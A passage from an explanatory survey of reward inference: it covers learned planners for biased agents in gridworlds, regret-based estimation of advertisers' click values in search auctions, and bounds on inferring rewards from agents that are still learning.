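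- A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter foresees this temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route around it.
- A myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead.
- An overconfident agent overestimates the chance that a move will have its most likely result.
- An underconfident agent underestimates that chance.

Each of the six agents also had a noisy version, which applied the Boltzmann formula to the agent's own Q-values. To score an inferred reward, the researchers planned optimally with it and measured how much of the maximum true reward the resulting policy earned.

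For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate simulated optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents, then used it to infer rewards. They also tried an exact planner, soft value iteration, which replaces the maximum with a smooth function so that gradients can pass through it. The table gives the percentage of reward obtained. The columns for six agents are simple means of the published scores.

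| Planner used by the observer | All 12 agents | 6 without noise | 6 with noise | Optimal agent | Boltzmann agent | Noisy naive discounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Network assuming Boltzmann choice | 79.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
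| Exact soft value iteration | 71.9 | 95.8 | 48.1 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| Network assuming optimality | 67.0 | 86.6 | 47.4 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Learned, no optimal start or known rewards | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

On average, both learned planners did better than either fixed assumption. But for agents without noise, they did only about as well as the network that assumed optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals that square's location, whatever the agent's bias. The score depends largely on finding that square, so it may not reflect many errors in the rest of the reward function.

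The best evidence that the network learned a systematic bias, not just the amount of noise, comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. With some rewards known, the learned planner scored 98.5% on the naive discounter and 98.8% on the sophisticated one, more than 20 points above the scores from either fixed assumption. These two agents also account for its lead over the planner that started from optimal, which was slightly ahead on the other ten (88.4% against 87.7%). Shah told Filan he had expected known rewards to help much more.

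Learning the planner and the rewards together, without known rewards or a start from optimality, scored near zero, which is what a random reward would earn because the true rewards were roughly symmetric around zero. Yet this version was the best at predicting actions when the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same. It predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, against 64% for the version that started from optimal. The exact planner predicted only 26%, when a random guess among five actions would get 20%, but its inferred reward earned 98.1% of the maximum. Choosing among these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have selected the one with the useless reward. Ties between equally good actions lower all the accuracy figures, but they don't explain why the ranking reversed between prediction and reward.

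### Whether approximation costs more than learning gains

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner "is dwarfed by the loss" from replacing an exact planner with a network. They base this on the optimal agent, for which the exact planner scores 98.1%, about 10 points more than the learned planners. (They report 86.2% in the text for the version that starts from an assumption of optimality, but in their table this figure belongs to a variant that alternates between training the planner and the rewards.) Averaged over all the agents, though, learning gained 7 to 10 points over the network that assumed Boltzmann choice and about 20 over the one that assumed optimality, which is about as much as the loss or more.

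The optimal agent is also a favourable case for the exact planner, which averaged 71.9% over all twelve agents, well below both learned planners. The conclusion that a slightly wrong exact planner is better than an approximate learned one does hold for the six agents without noise. The exact planner averaged 95.8% on them, although five had biases that it did not model. On the agents with noise, it averaged 48.1%, and it scored only 8.7% on each of the Boltzmann and noisy overconfident agents. Shah and colleagues do not discuss these failures.

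The experiment doesn't compare against an exact planner matched to each agent, such as an exact Boltzmann planner for the noisy agents. Shah told Filan that a true Boltzmann model would do better than a network trained to imitate one. That seems likely, but without that comparison nobody can say how much approximation worsens reward inference for noisy agents.

Later work suggests that much of the loss came from the particular network and from inverting it. On the same gridworlds, Schwarzer and colleagues tested a method that learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour. With 5,000 pairs of policies and known rewards, it came close to the maximum score for every type of agent. It matched or beat Shah and colleagues' known-reward algorithm in every condition. They conjecture that it does better because it doesn't have to approximate the planner and then invert the approximation. However,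 the method doesn't produce a planner, so it gives the observer no description of the agent's biases.

The direct method also worked outside gridworlds. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal, against 90% with the true reward. But the method needs many labels. When the demonstrator instead circled a wrong position, the policy covered 78% of the distance with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, and 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. When the labelled states missed regions that a policy might explore, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks there that the policy could exploit. Scripts generated the demonstrations, so these results, like those of Shah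 and colleagues, don't show that the approach works on people.

### Fixing the reward and inferring the bias

Shah and colleagues concluded that observers need something between a fully learned planner and a fixed one. One such compromise is to keep the Boltzmann formula but let β vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of a language model's outputs. The method gives each judgement its own β, based on how reliable that judgement is likely to be. A low β only makes a biased judgement count for less, whereas a model of the bias could be used to infer what the person would have chosen without it.

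In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) describe a more general compromise. They write the planner as a formula with interpretable parameters, including the reward, and the observer chooses which parameters to fix and which to infer. Inferring only the reward gives ordinary IRL. In their main example, they instead fix the reward and infer how consistently the agent chooses, how optimistic its beliefs are, and how readily it changes them. They object that Shah and colleagues' learned planner is not interpretable.

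Ordinary IRL can attribute the effects of an agent's biases to its preferences, as a simulation of medical diagnosis shows. A doctor can order tests that are 70% accurate and each reduce the reward by 1, or stop and give a diagnosis, which earns 10 if it is right and loses 36 if it is wrong. An unbiased doctor diagnoses disease after three positive tests. Two biased doctors do so after two, one because she overreacts to the evidence and the other because she needs less certainty. Ordinary IRL, which assumes that both are rational, infers that their penalty for a wrong diagnosis is 2.7 and 2.6 times the reward for a right one, when the true ratio is 3.6. These estimates understate how much the doctors dislike errors and are too close to tell the two apart. When they fixed the reward at its true value, Jarrett and colleagues could distinguish the two biases.

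They also applied the method to decisions about brain scans for 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. The results suggested that clinicians were less optimistic about patients over 75 and about carriers of a genetic risk factor. The researchers chose the reward themselves, subtracting 1 for each scan and adding 2.5 for reaching more than 90% certainty about the patient's condition. If clinicians valued certainty more for older patients, that preference could appear as a difference in optimism. In both examples, the method infers the agent's biases given an assumed reward.

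### Predicting human choices without separating out a reward

Much larger models can now predict human choices in many tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and described each experiment in words. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, to predict these choices, and called the resulting model *Centaur*. For participants left out of the training data, Centaur gave the actual choice a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for specialised cognitive models. It also predicted choices better than a cognitive model on a familiar task with a new cover story and on a gambling task with an additional option.

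These tests measure how well Centaur predicts and simulates choices, not whether it can infer a reward. Centaur takes a description of the experiment and the person's earlier choices and gives probabilities for the next choice, with no separate component for the person's reward. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition, and that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. For reward inference, the lack of a separate reward matters more than the accuracy, since the most accurate predictor in Shah and colleagues' experiment had learned a useless reward.

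Centaur could still be part of a method for inferring rewards. If an observer changes the payoffs in the description of an experiment, the predicted choices should change too, so the model may work as an approximate planner for rewards that can be put into words. The observer could then search for the payoffs that best explain a new person's choices, much as Shah and colleagues did with their network. This would work only if Centaur responds to changed payoffs as people do, and if the participants in the original experiments wanted to earn the stated payoffs rather than, for example, to finish quickly.

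## Bidders in online auctions: inferring value from low regret

An observer can also leave the planner unspecified and assume only that it serves the agent well. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) does this for companies that advertise on a search engine. The search engine records every bid, but not what a click is worth to the advertiser. Economists usually infer this value by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each bid is the best response to everyone else's. But advertisers keep starting new campaigns and changing their bids, often with software, so the market may never reach an equilibrium. The paper assumes only that an advertiser's bids earned nearly as much as the best single bid would have earned over the same period. Many simple learning algorithms achieve this, and the observer doesn't need to know which one the advertiser uses.

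### How the auction works

Each search triggers an auction for the advertising slots on the results page. In a generalised second-price auction, the search engine multiplies each bid by a score for the advertiser and assigns the slots, top slot first, from the highest product to the lowest. Higher slots get more clicks. Advertisers pay only for clicks, and the price of a click is the lowest bid that would have kept the slot.

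An advertiser may do better by bidding less than a click is worth. Suppose a click is worth 7, all scores are equal, and the other bids are 4 and 1. A bid of 6 wins the top slot at 4 per click, for a profit of 3 per click. A bid of 3 wins the second slot at 1 per click, for a profit of 6 per click. If the top slot gets 0.14 clicks per search and the second gets 0.10, the bid of 6 earns 0.42 per search and the bid of 3 earns 0.60. The search engine therefore can't assume that a bid equals the value of a click.

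The advertiser's average payoff is v·P − C, where v is the value of a click, P is the average number of clicks per round and C is the average cost per round. A round is a batch of auctions, since advertisers can't change their bids after every search. The search engine can calculate what P and C would have been for any other bid by rerunning past auctions with that bid in place of the real one. The only unknown is v, which the method assumes is constant.

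### The limits that other bids place on value

For an alternative bid b′, let ΔP and ΔC be the changes in average clicks and cost if the advertiser had bid b′ in every round and everyone else had bid as they did. The advertiser's average regret is at most ε if, for every b′,

v · ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε.

If a different bid would have won more clicks, the extra clicks would have been worth no more than their extra cost plus the allowed regret. Such bids set upper limits on v, and bids that would have won fewer clicks set lower limits.

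Suppose an advertiser's bids win 0.10 clicks a round at a cost of 0.30. A higher bid would have won 0.14 clicks at a cost of 0.50. The additional 0.04 clicks would have cost 0.20, so 0.04v ≤ 0.20 + ε, which gives v ≤ 5 + 25ε. A lower bid would have won 0.06 clicks at a cost of 0.12, losing 0.04 clicks and saving 0.18, so −0.04v ≤ −0.18 + ε, which gives v ≥ 4.5 − 25ε. With zero regret, a click is worth between 4.5 and 5.

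| Allowed regret per round | Lowest value of a click | Highest value of a click |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 4.25 | 5.25 |
| 0.05 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 10 |

If a click is worth 4.75, the advertiser earns 0.175 a round, so a regret of 0.05 is more than a quarter of its profit. The lower limit in the last row comes from a third alternative, not bidding at all. Not bidding would have lost 0.10 clicks and saved 0.30 a round, so v ≥ 3 − 10ε, which is the stricter lower limit once ε exceeds 0.10.

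Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs (v, ε) that satisfy these inequalities the rationalizable set. Each alternative bid rules out everything on one side of a straight line, so the set is convex and contains a single interval of values for each level of regret. We can't tell from the bids which level is right, because the same bids could come from an advertiser who values a click at 4.75 and has no regret, or from one who values it at 6 and has a regret of 0.04.

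Avoiding the equilibrium assumption requires little extra data. When clicks and costs change smoothly enough with the bid, the error in the estimated set shrinks at least as fast as (log N / N)^(1/3), where N is the number of auctions sampled, compared with N^(−1/3) for the corresponding equilibrium method.

The method makes two normative assumptions that rule out the contrived explanations Armstrong and Mindermann constructed. The first is a payoff formula that has only one unknown and always counts payments as losses. The second is that the advertiser has low regret, which excludes an advertiser who is trying to do as badly as possible. Expressing the payoff in money also fixes the scale of v.

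### Results on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertising accounts on Bing, all in the same industry. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, because these were more likely to use bidding algorithms. Each account had many listings, which are individual ads with their own bids. For each listing, they chose the value that minimised regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

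In a typical account, the average bid was about 60% of the inferred value. About 30% of listings had almost no regret or negative regret. Regret can be negative because varying a bid can earn more than any fixed bid. The regret of the remaining 70% was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% of the best payoff.

Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that advertisers were still learning how to bid on the listings where their regret was higher. But a loss of 40% is not low regret, and another possible cause is that the payoff formula is wrong for that advertiser. The researchers did not know the true values, so they could not measure how accurate their estimates were.

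### A test with known values

*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) tested the method on 120 people who played advertisers in a laboratory. They played in groups of five for 25 minutes, with one auction per second, and could change their bids at any time. The experimenters randomly assigned each player a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click, and paid players according to their final balance. Half the players were told their value, and the others had to work it out from their earnings.

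Half the groups used the generalised second-price auction, and the others used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which bidding one's true value is always optimal. In both auctions, players changed their bids more often as the game went on. To estimate a player's value, Nisan and Noti took the last 750 auctions, calculated the player's regret for every value from 1 to 60, and chose the value with the least regret.

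In the VCG auction, the regret method had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 23.37% of the true value. The equilibrium method, which takes a player's average bid as the value, had an error of 23.38%. In the generalised second-price auction, the regret method had an error of 25.51%, against 28.94% and 30.60% for two equilibrium methods. Only the difference between the regret method and the less accurate equilibrium method was statistically significant. The main advantage of the regret method is that the same procedure works for both auctions, whereas the equilibrium methods need a separate theory for each.

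All the methods did worst on players with low values. Players with a value of 45 lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with a value of 21 lost more than half. The low-value players bid too much, and in the generalised second-price auction the regret method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average. These players' regret stayed high after the first half of the game, so high regret does not always mean that an agent is still learning.

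Because the experimenters assigned the values at random, the overbidding can't be due to differences between the people. Nisan and Noti suggest that players with low values got frustrated at repeatedly getting the bottom slots, even though those slots were the right ones for them. They treat the overbidding as irrational because it cost the players money. But a player who enjoyed winning would also overbid, and that enjoyment would appear in the method's estimate as a higher value per click.

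### Using more than the lowest regret

The value with the least regret can be a poor estimate if regret rises much faster on one side of it than on the other. In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), Nisan and Noti give an example from a two-player game with one unknown payoff. Regret was lowest at 13 and rose steeply above it but slowly below it, so a payoff somewhat below 13 was more plausible than one above it. They therefore averaged all the candidate payoffs, weighting each by exp(−λ · regret), where λ measures how strongly people avoid regret. The average was 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10.

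They also applied this method to the auction experiment. The table gives root-mean-square errors in coins. The last row gives the error from guessing the average value, 33, for every player.

| Method | VCG auction | Generalised second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 6.46 | 9.73 and 9.87 |
| Least regret | 6.26 | 8.02 |
| Average weighted by regret | 4.22 | 5.09 |
| Guessing 33 for everyone | 8.49 | 8.49 |

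In the generalised second-price auction, the least-regret estimate was only slightly better than guessing the average, and both equilibrium methods were worse. An observer of a real market wouldn't know the average, but the comparison shows how little these three methods revealed about individual players. The weighted average did much better, and it still did better across a wide range of λ. Some of the gain may come from pulling every estimate towards the middle of the candidate range, since a λ of zero gives the average of all the candidates.

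### Predicting the next bid

To predict an advertiser's next bid, an observer needs to know how the advertiser changes its bids and what a click is worth to it. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, used two weeks of Bing data on thousands of bidders. They first estimated each bidder's value with the weighted average, without assuming any particular algorithm. They then fitted several update rules to the bids. One of the best was gradient descent, which moves the bid a little in the direction that would have increased the last payoff.

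When the market stayed much the same, this model's predictions of a series of bids were off by 12.0% on average, slightly worse than the 10.4% of a standard machine-learning method that used only past bids. When the researchers trained on night-time bids and predicted the higher daytime ones, the model had an error of 16.5%, compared with 19.1% for the best method that used only past bids. This suggests that the inferred values capture something about what bidders want.

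Noti and Syrgkanis also found evidence that the payoff formula was incomplete. Adding a term for how close an ad came to a target level of visibility reduced the median error from 9.3% to 7.8% when the market was stable. If advertisers value visibility as well as clicks, a method that infers only the value of a click will attribute some of the value of visibility to clicks.

### Several unknown values

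An agent that chooses among different products or advertising slots may value each one differently. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent with k options, each with an unknown average value between 0 and 1. In every round, the agent and the observer see what each option costs and the agent picks one, but the observer never sees the reward.

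If the agent picks option A when it costs 0.3 more than option B, then A is worth at least 0.3 more to the agent, less any regret in that round. If the agent picks B when A costs 0.5 more, then A is worth at most 0.5 more, plus any regret. As costs change, such choices narrow the possible values. The observer predicts the option that is best for the largest share of those values.

Suppose the observer knows an upper limit, f(T), on the agent's total regret by round T, where regret is the loss compared with the best option in each round. Alaei and colleagues proved that the total regret of the predicted choices, judged by the agent's true values, is at most of order k⁴(f(T) + 1) log T, where k is the number of options. If f(T) grows like the square root of T, the average regret of an assistant that made the predicted choices would go to zero. But with ten options k⁴ is 10,000, so this could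 take a very long time. They also showed that no method can guarantee a total regret below k/4, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

The guarantee is about choices and does not require the observer to learn the values exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study low-regret agents with more general reward functions.

### What the observer needs to know

To infer a single value this way, the observer must know everything about the payoff except one number and be able to calculate what other actions would have earned. A search engine can do this by rerunning its own auctions, but most observers have no equivalent. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that an observer can instead estimate these payoffs if the agent sometimes tries each action at random and the observer knows the probabilities. If a seller charges a price of 8 in a random tenth of rounds,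 the observer can multiply the sales in those rounds by ten, count the other rounds as zero, and average over all rounds. The result estimates the average sales per round if the seller had always charged 8. This method doesn't work for a price the seller never tries.

The same approach can infer a seller's costs from its prices. *Estimation of Games under No Regret* (Lomys and Magnolfi, 2024) uses a version of it to estimate the costs of sellers in an online marketplace for used smartphones. Hartline describes a proposal in which regulators would find the cost that gives a seller the least regret, and treat its pricing software as uncompetitive if that regret is still high. The proposal uses a stricter kind of regret, which also counts what the seller could have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. In simulations, some sellers passed this test even though their prices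 were too high, because the same prices would have been competitive if their costs had been higher.

Many advertisers also have a fixed budget or a target return on their spending, which the formula v·P − C leaves out. An advertiser that has spent its budget may look as if it doesn't value the clicks it is missing. Such limits also make low regret harder to achieve. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) proved that no efficient method of adjusting bids can guarantee every bidder low regret while respecting these limits, even if the platform coordinates all the bids. The proof assumes that certain problems computer scientists believe to be hard are in fact hard. In the paper's simulations of three bidders using common algorithms, the bids cycled and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

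The theorem concerns the worst case, so regret may still be low in a particular market. The observer can partly check this by finding the lowest regret that fits the data. If that minimum is high, the bidder did not have low regret, at least under the assumed payoff. A low minimum is inconclusive, because the bidder may still have high regret at its true value.

When an advertiser uses bidding software, the value inferred from the bids may not be the advertiser's true value. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) reports that in second-price auctions, users can gain by giving their own bidding software a false value. The software then has low regret for the false value, so the observer infers that value.

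## Agents that are still learning

In 1998 Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could find an agent's reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) quote him in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. An agent that is still learning may reveal more than an expert, because it tries the worse actions and abandons some sooner than others. But it makes its early choices before it knows which actions it prefers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Russell, study how much of the reward function an observer can recover from such an agent's actions.

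### Two kinds of learner and three measures of error

In the simplest version there is one state, so the reward function is one number for each action. For example, someone picks a thriller, comedy or horror film every evening, then finds out how much they enjoy it. The observer sees only the choices and estimates the three rewards before each new choice. When there are several states, the observer estimates Q-values instead.

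Abdel Sadek and colleagues make one of two assumptions about the agent. The first is that it is a no-regret learner, whose total regret after T choices is at most f(T), a function that grows more slowly than T. The second is that it is Boltzmann-rational with a fixed β but uses its current estimates of the rewards in place of the true ones. These estimates must converge to the true rewards, in the sense that the largest error at each step, summed over T steps, is at most f(T).

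They score the observer in three ways, adding up the error over all steps:

- The best-response distance is the reward lost by taking the action that the observer's estimate ranks highest.
- The policy distance compares the Boltzmann policies that the estimated and true rewards would produce. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
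- The largest error is the biggest difference between the estimated and true reward of any action.

Suppose the true rewards are 1 for thrillers, 0.9 for comedies and 0 for horror, and the observer swaps the values for comedies and horror. The best-response distance is zero, because thrillers still have the highest reward. With β = 2, the KL divergence is 0.63, and the largest error in any reward is 0.9.

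Requiring the observer to give an estimate at every step, rather than only at the end, makes little difference. When the measure is the largest error, an observer whose estimates are good at most steps can average them into a good final one. The observer can also take a method that gives a good final estimate and rerun it at every step, which multiplies the bound on total error by at most about log T.

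### Why low regret is not enough

Suppose the agent chooses a thriller every evening. It has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and the other two genres are worth 0, or if all three genres are worth 1/3 each, since no other choice would have been better. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the observer has to give the same estimates.

The two reward functions differ by 2/3 in the value of thrillers, so the distances from any guess to the two must add up to at least 2/3. Over T evenings these distances add up to at least 2T/3, so the total error is at least T/3 for at least one of the two reward functions. The average error for that function is therefore at least 1/3, however long the observer watches. The policy distance has the same problem, because no estimate can produce a policy close to those of both reward functions. With β = 2, the flat reward gives each genre a probability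 of 33%, while the other gives thrillers 79%.

Both reward functions sum to 1, so fixing the sum in advance doesn't distinguish them. A real learner would at least try the other genres, but that isn't enough to identify the rewards either. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that chooses at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to whichever action gave the best rewards. If the random phase has the right length, this is a no-regret learner. How often it tries each action in that phase does not depend on the rewards, so the observer learns which action came out best but not by how much. The observer can learn more when the agent's exploration depends on the rewards in a way the observer knows.

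### Copying the last action

The observer can still do well on the best-response distance by assigning a reward of 1 to the agent's last choice and 0 to everything else. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer loses at most 1 on the first evening, when it has to guess. On every later evening, it picks the film genre the agent picked the evening before, so it loses exactly what the agent lost then. The agent loses at most f(T) in total, so the observer loses at most 1 + f(T). With several states, the observer copies the agent's last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

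An observer who infers the reward function only from the agent's last action is imitating the agent. The function marks that action as best, but its other values carry no information about what the agent prefers. If the agent last watched a thriller and the film service then runs out of them, the inferred reward ranks comedies and horror equally, even if the agent loves one and hates the other. The method also repeats every experiment the agent makes, so after the agent tries a horror film and dislikes it, the observer recommends horror. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that knowing only the best action may not be very useful, and say they would prefer rewards that still lead to good behaviour in a different environment.

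### Inferring rewards from how often the agent chooses each action

As in the walk home, how often a Boltzmann-rational agent takes the worse actions shows how much worse they are. Taking the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula gives

log p(a) = βR(a) − log Z,

where Z is the sum in the formula's denominator and is the same for every action. Subtracting the average of log p over all the actions removes Z. If the rewards sum to zero, this leaves

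R(a) = (1/β) · [log p(a) − average of log p].

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' averaging method uses the observed frequencies in place of p. Suppose the agent has chosen thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and horror 10%. The logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, and their average is −1.42. Subtracting the average gives 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Dividing by β = 2 gives inferred rewards of 0.53, −0.09 and −0.44.

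If these rewards are right, the agent loses about 0.22 per evening compared with always choosing thrillers, and this loss doesn't shrink with time, so the agent is not a no-regret learner. The observer can learn how it values comedies and horror only because it keeps choosing them even though thrillers have a higher reward. An observer who copied the agent's last action would also lose about 0.22 per evening. The averaging method would recommend thrillers every time, because it ranks the agent's most frequent choice highest.

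### If β is wrong

The same frequencies give different rewards under different values of β:

| Assumed β | Thrillers | Comedies | Horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| 2 | 0.53 | −0.09 | −0.44 |
| 4 | 0.27 | −0.05 | −0.22 |

A wrong β only rescales the rewards, so the error matters when an assistant compares them with something measured separately. Suppose a thriller costs 0.8 more to rent than a comedy, in the same units as the reward. If the assistant assumes β = 2, it infers that a thriller is worth 0.63 more than a comedy, so it should recommend the comedy. If it assumes β = 1, the inferred difference is 1.25, so it should recommend the thriller.

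More observations of the same kind can't correct β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration task in which the observer already knows the reward. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) used such a task in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, collecting five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. In simulations where the feedback followed the Boltzmann formula, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one.

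They also found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Their observer chose among a fixed set of candidate reward functions, so it couldn't always make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. Suppose one option is better than another by 1 and a person picks the worse one by mistake. An observer that assumes β = 1 then favours the opposite preference by about 3 to 1, while one that assumes β = 5 favours it by about 150 to 1 and needs much more evidence to recover. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward fits at least as well as any other for any assumed β, so a low value is the safer guess.

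### How fast the estimates improve

Let n be the number of choices the observer has seen so far, N the number it will see in total, and k the number of actions. Let κ be the probability of the rarest action, taking the lower of its observed frequency and its true Boltzmann probability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error after n choices is at most

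(2/βκ) · √(2 log(2kN/δ) / n) + f(n)/(κn)

at every step after the agent has tried every action.

The square-root term is sampling error. Even if the agent's policy never changed, the frequencies in a finite sample would differ from its choice probabilities. The f(n) term is learning error, which arises because the agent made some choices while its own estimates were wrong. The κ in both denominators comes from taking logarithms. An error of 0.01 in a frequency of 0.7 changes the logarithm by about 0.014, but the same error in a frequency of 0.1 changes it by about 0.1.

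For the film example, take κ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and f(n) = √n. After 1,000 choices, the bound allows a sampling error of 1.53 and a learning error of 0.32, which is too loose to be useful because the rewards are only 0.97 apart. After 100,000 choices, the limits fall to 0.18 and 0.03. The bound is conservative, however. If the agent had already finished learning, the typical sampling error in the reward for horror after 1,000 choices would be about 0.04.

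Learning error lasts because the method gives the first choice as much weight as the latest. Suppose the agent chooses at random for 100 evenings and then switches to 70%, 20% and 10%. Leaving out sampling error, the observer infers:

| Choices seen | Thrillers | Comedies | Horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.26 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | −0.09 | −0.43 |
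| True reward | 0.53 | −0.09 | −0.44 |

Ignoring the first 100 evenings would remove this error, but the observer doesn't know when the agent stopped learning. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) instead infers what the agent currently believes about the rewards, whether or not those beliefs are true. The method needs a good estimate of the agent's choice probabilities at each step, and it becomes unreliable once the agent has settled on one action.

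The averaging method also gets worse as the agent makes fewer mistakes. If one of two actions is better by 1, an agent with β = 2 takes the worse one 12% of the time, and the factor 2/βκ is about 8. With β = 10, it takes the worse action about once in 22,000 choices, and the factor is about 4,400.

### What is proved, impossible and open

The results are the same for one state and for several:

| Measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann-rational learner |
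|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | Proved, by copying | Conjectured |
| Policy distance | Impossible | Conjectured |
| Largest error | Impossible | Proved, by averaging |

"Impossible" means that no method can guarantee an average error that goes to zero. The conjectured cases are partly settled, at least with one state. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best action, and the KL divergence is at most 2βe. So this loss and the KL divergence both go to zero whenever the averaging method's largest error does.

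How fast they can fall is still an open question. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that, with one state, some method has a total policy distance of order β√(kT), which doesn't depend on how rare the rarest action is. This can't be true of every agent their assumption allows, because the conjectured rate doesn't depend on how slowly the agent learns either. If the agent's total error grows like T^0.9, two reward functions about T^(−0.1) apart can produce the same behaviour. The KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between the reward functions, so its total over T steps can grow like T^0.8, which is faster than √T.

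### What the averaging method still assumes

The method requires β to be known and constant, but people often become more consistent with practice. Suppose an agent chooses between two options whose rewards differ by 1, and its β is 1 for the first half of the observations and 3 for the second. It takes the better option 84% of the time overall, and an observer who assumes the average β of 2 infers a difference of 0.84. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out another limit of the model, which is that a person with limited abilities may never arrive at correct estimates, however long they practise.

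The observer also has to know the sum of the rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices. The sum isn't needed to choose between films, but an assistant deciding whether to suggest a film at all needs to know whether watching one with a reward of 0.53 is better than going to bed.

Every action has to occur at least once, because the logarithm of a zero frequency is undefined. The bound leaves out the observations before that happens, which could be most of them when there are thousands of films to choose from. With several states, the agent must try every action in a state before the method yields any information about that state. The bound also gives less weight to states the agent rarely visits.

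In that case the observer recovers Q-values and not rewards, and only up to a constant in each state. The walk home from the first section shows what this loses. At the junction, the street has a Q-value of −10 and the park route −8, so the centred values are −1 and 1. In the park there is only one way to go, so its centred value is 0. An observer who treats these as ordinary Q-values and works backwards through the Bellman equation infers the following rewards:

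| Move | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Junction to home, by the street | −10 | −1 |
| Junction to park | −6 | 1 |
| Park to home | −2 | 0 |

The inferred reward predicts the same choices, but it rewards the walker for reaching the park and not for walking through it. This is the shaping ambiguity again. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains how to remove this ambiguity for a Boltzmann-rational agent that has finished learning. The observer has to know the transition function, the discount rate and the true reward of one action in every state.

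### Why auctions reveal more

Nekipelov and colleagues also assumed only low regret, yet they could narrow down what a click was worth to an advertiser. Inference fails in the film example because a flat reward makes every choice equally good. An advertiser's payoff can't be flat in this way, because their model counts each payment as a known loss and leaves only the value of a click unknown. Even an advertiser who never changes its bid therefore reveals something about that value.

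In the earlier auction, the other bids are 4 and 1, and the top slot gets 0.14 clicks per search and the second 0.10. An advertiser that always bids 3 gets the second slot and pays 0.10 per search. The top slot would have brought 0.04 more clicks per search but cost 0.46 more. If the advertiser has no regret, a click is therefore worth at most 11.5 to it, and at least 1, since otherwise it would have done better not to bid.

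Now suppose the higher rival bid is 4 in half the rounds and 2 in the other half. The advertiser still bids 3 every time, and wins the top slot whenever the rival bids 2. A steady bid of 1.5 would have won the second slot in every round, which would have brought 0.02 fewer clicks on average and saved 0.09. A click must then be worth at least 4.5. The change in the rival's bid made this inference possible by creating an alternative that the advertiser turned down. Other rival bids would create more alternatives and could narrow the range further.

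Both features matter. Nekipelov and colleagues warn that in general games, with arbitrary unknowns in the payoff, the set of values consistent with low regret may have no useful structure. For the film-watcher, rental prices that change from day to day would help in the same way as changing costs did in Alaei and colleagues' method.

An observer who can pay the agent can create this variation. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an observer can learn the rewards of any no-regret learner, up to a constant. With a single agent, the observer starts by offering the same payment for every action. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the agent chose and raises the others, keeping the total the same. If a thriller is worth 0.4 more than a comedy, the average payments approach 0.8 for thrillers and 1.2 for comedies, which makes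 the two equally attractive. The difference between the average payments equals the difference in value, measured in money, so the observer doesn't need to know β.

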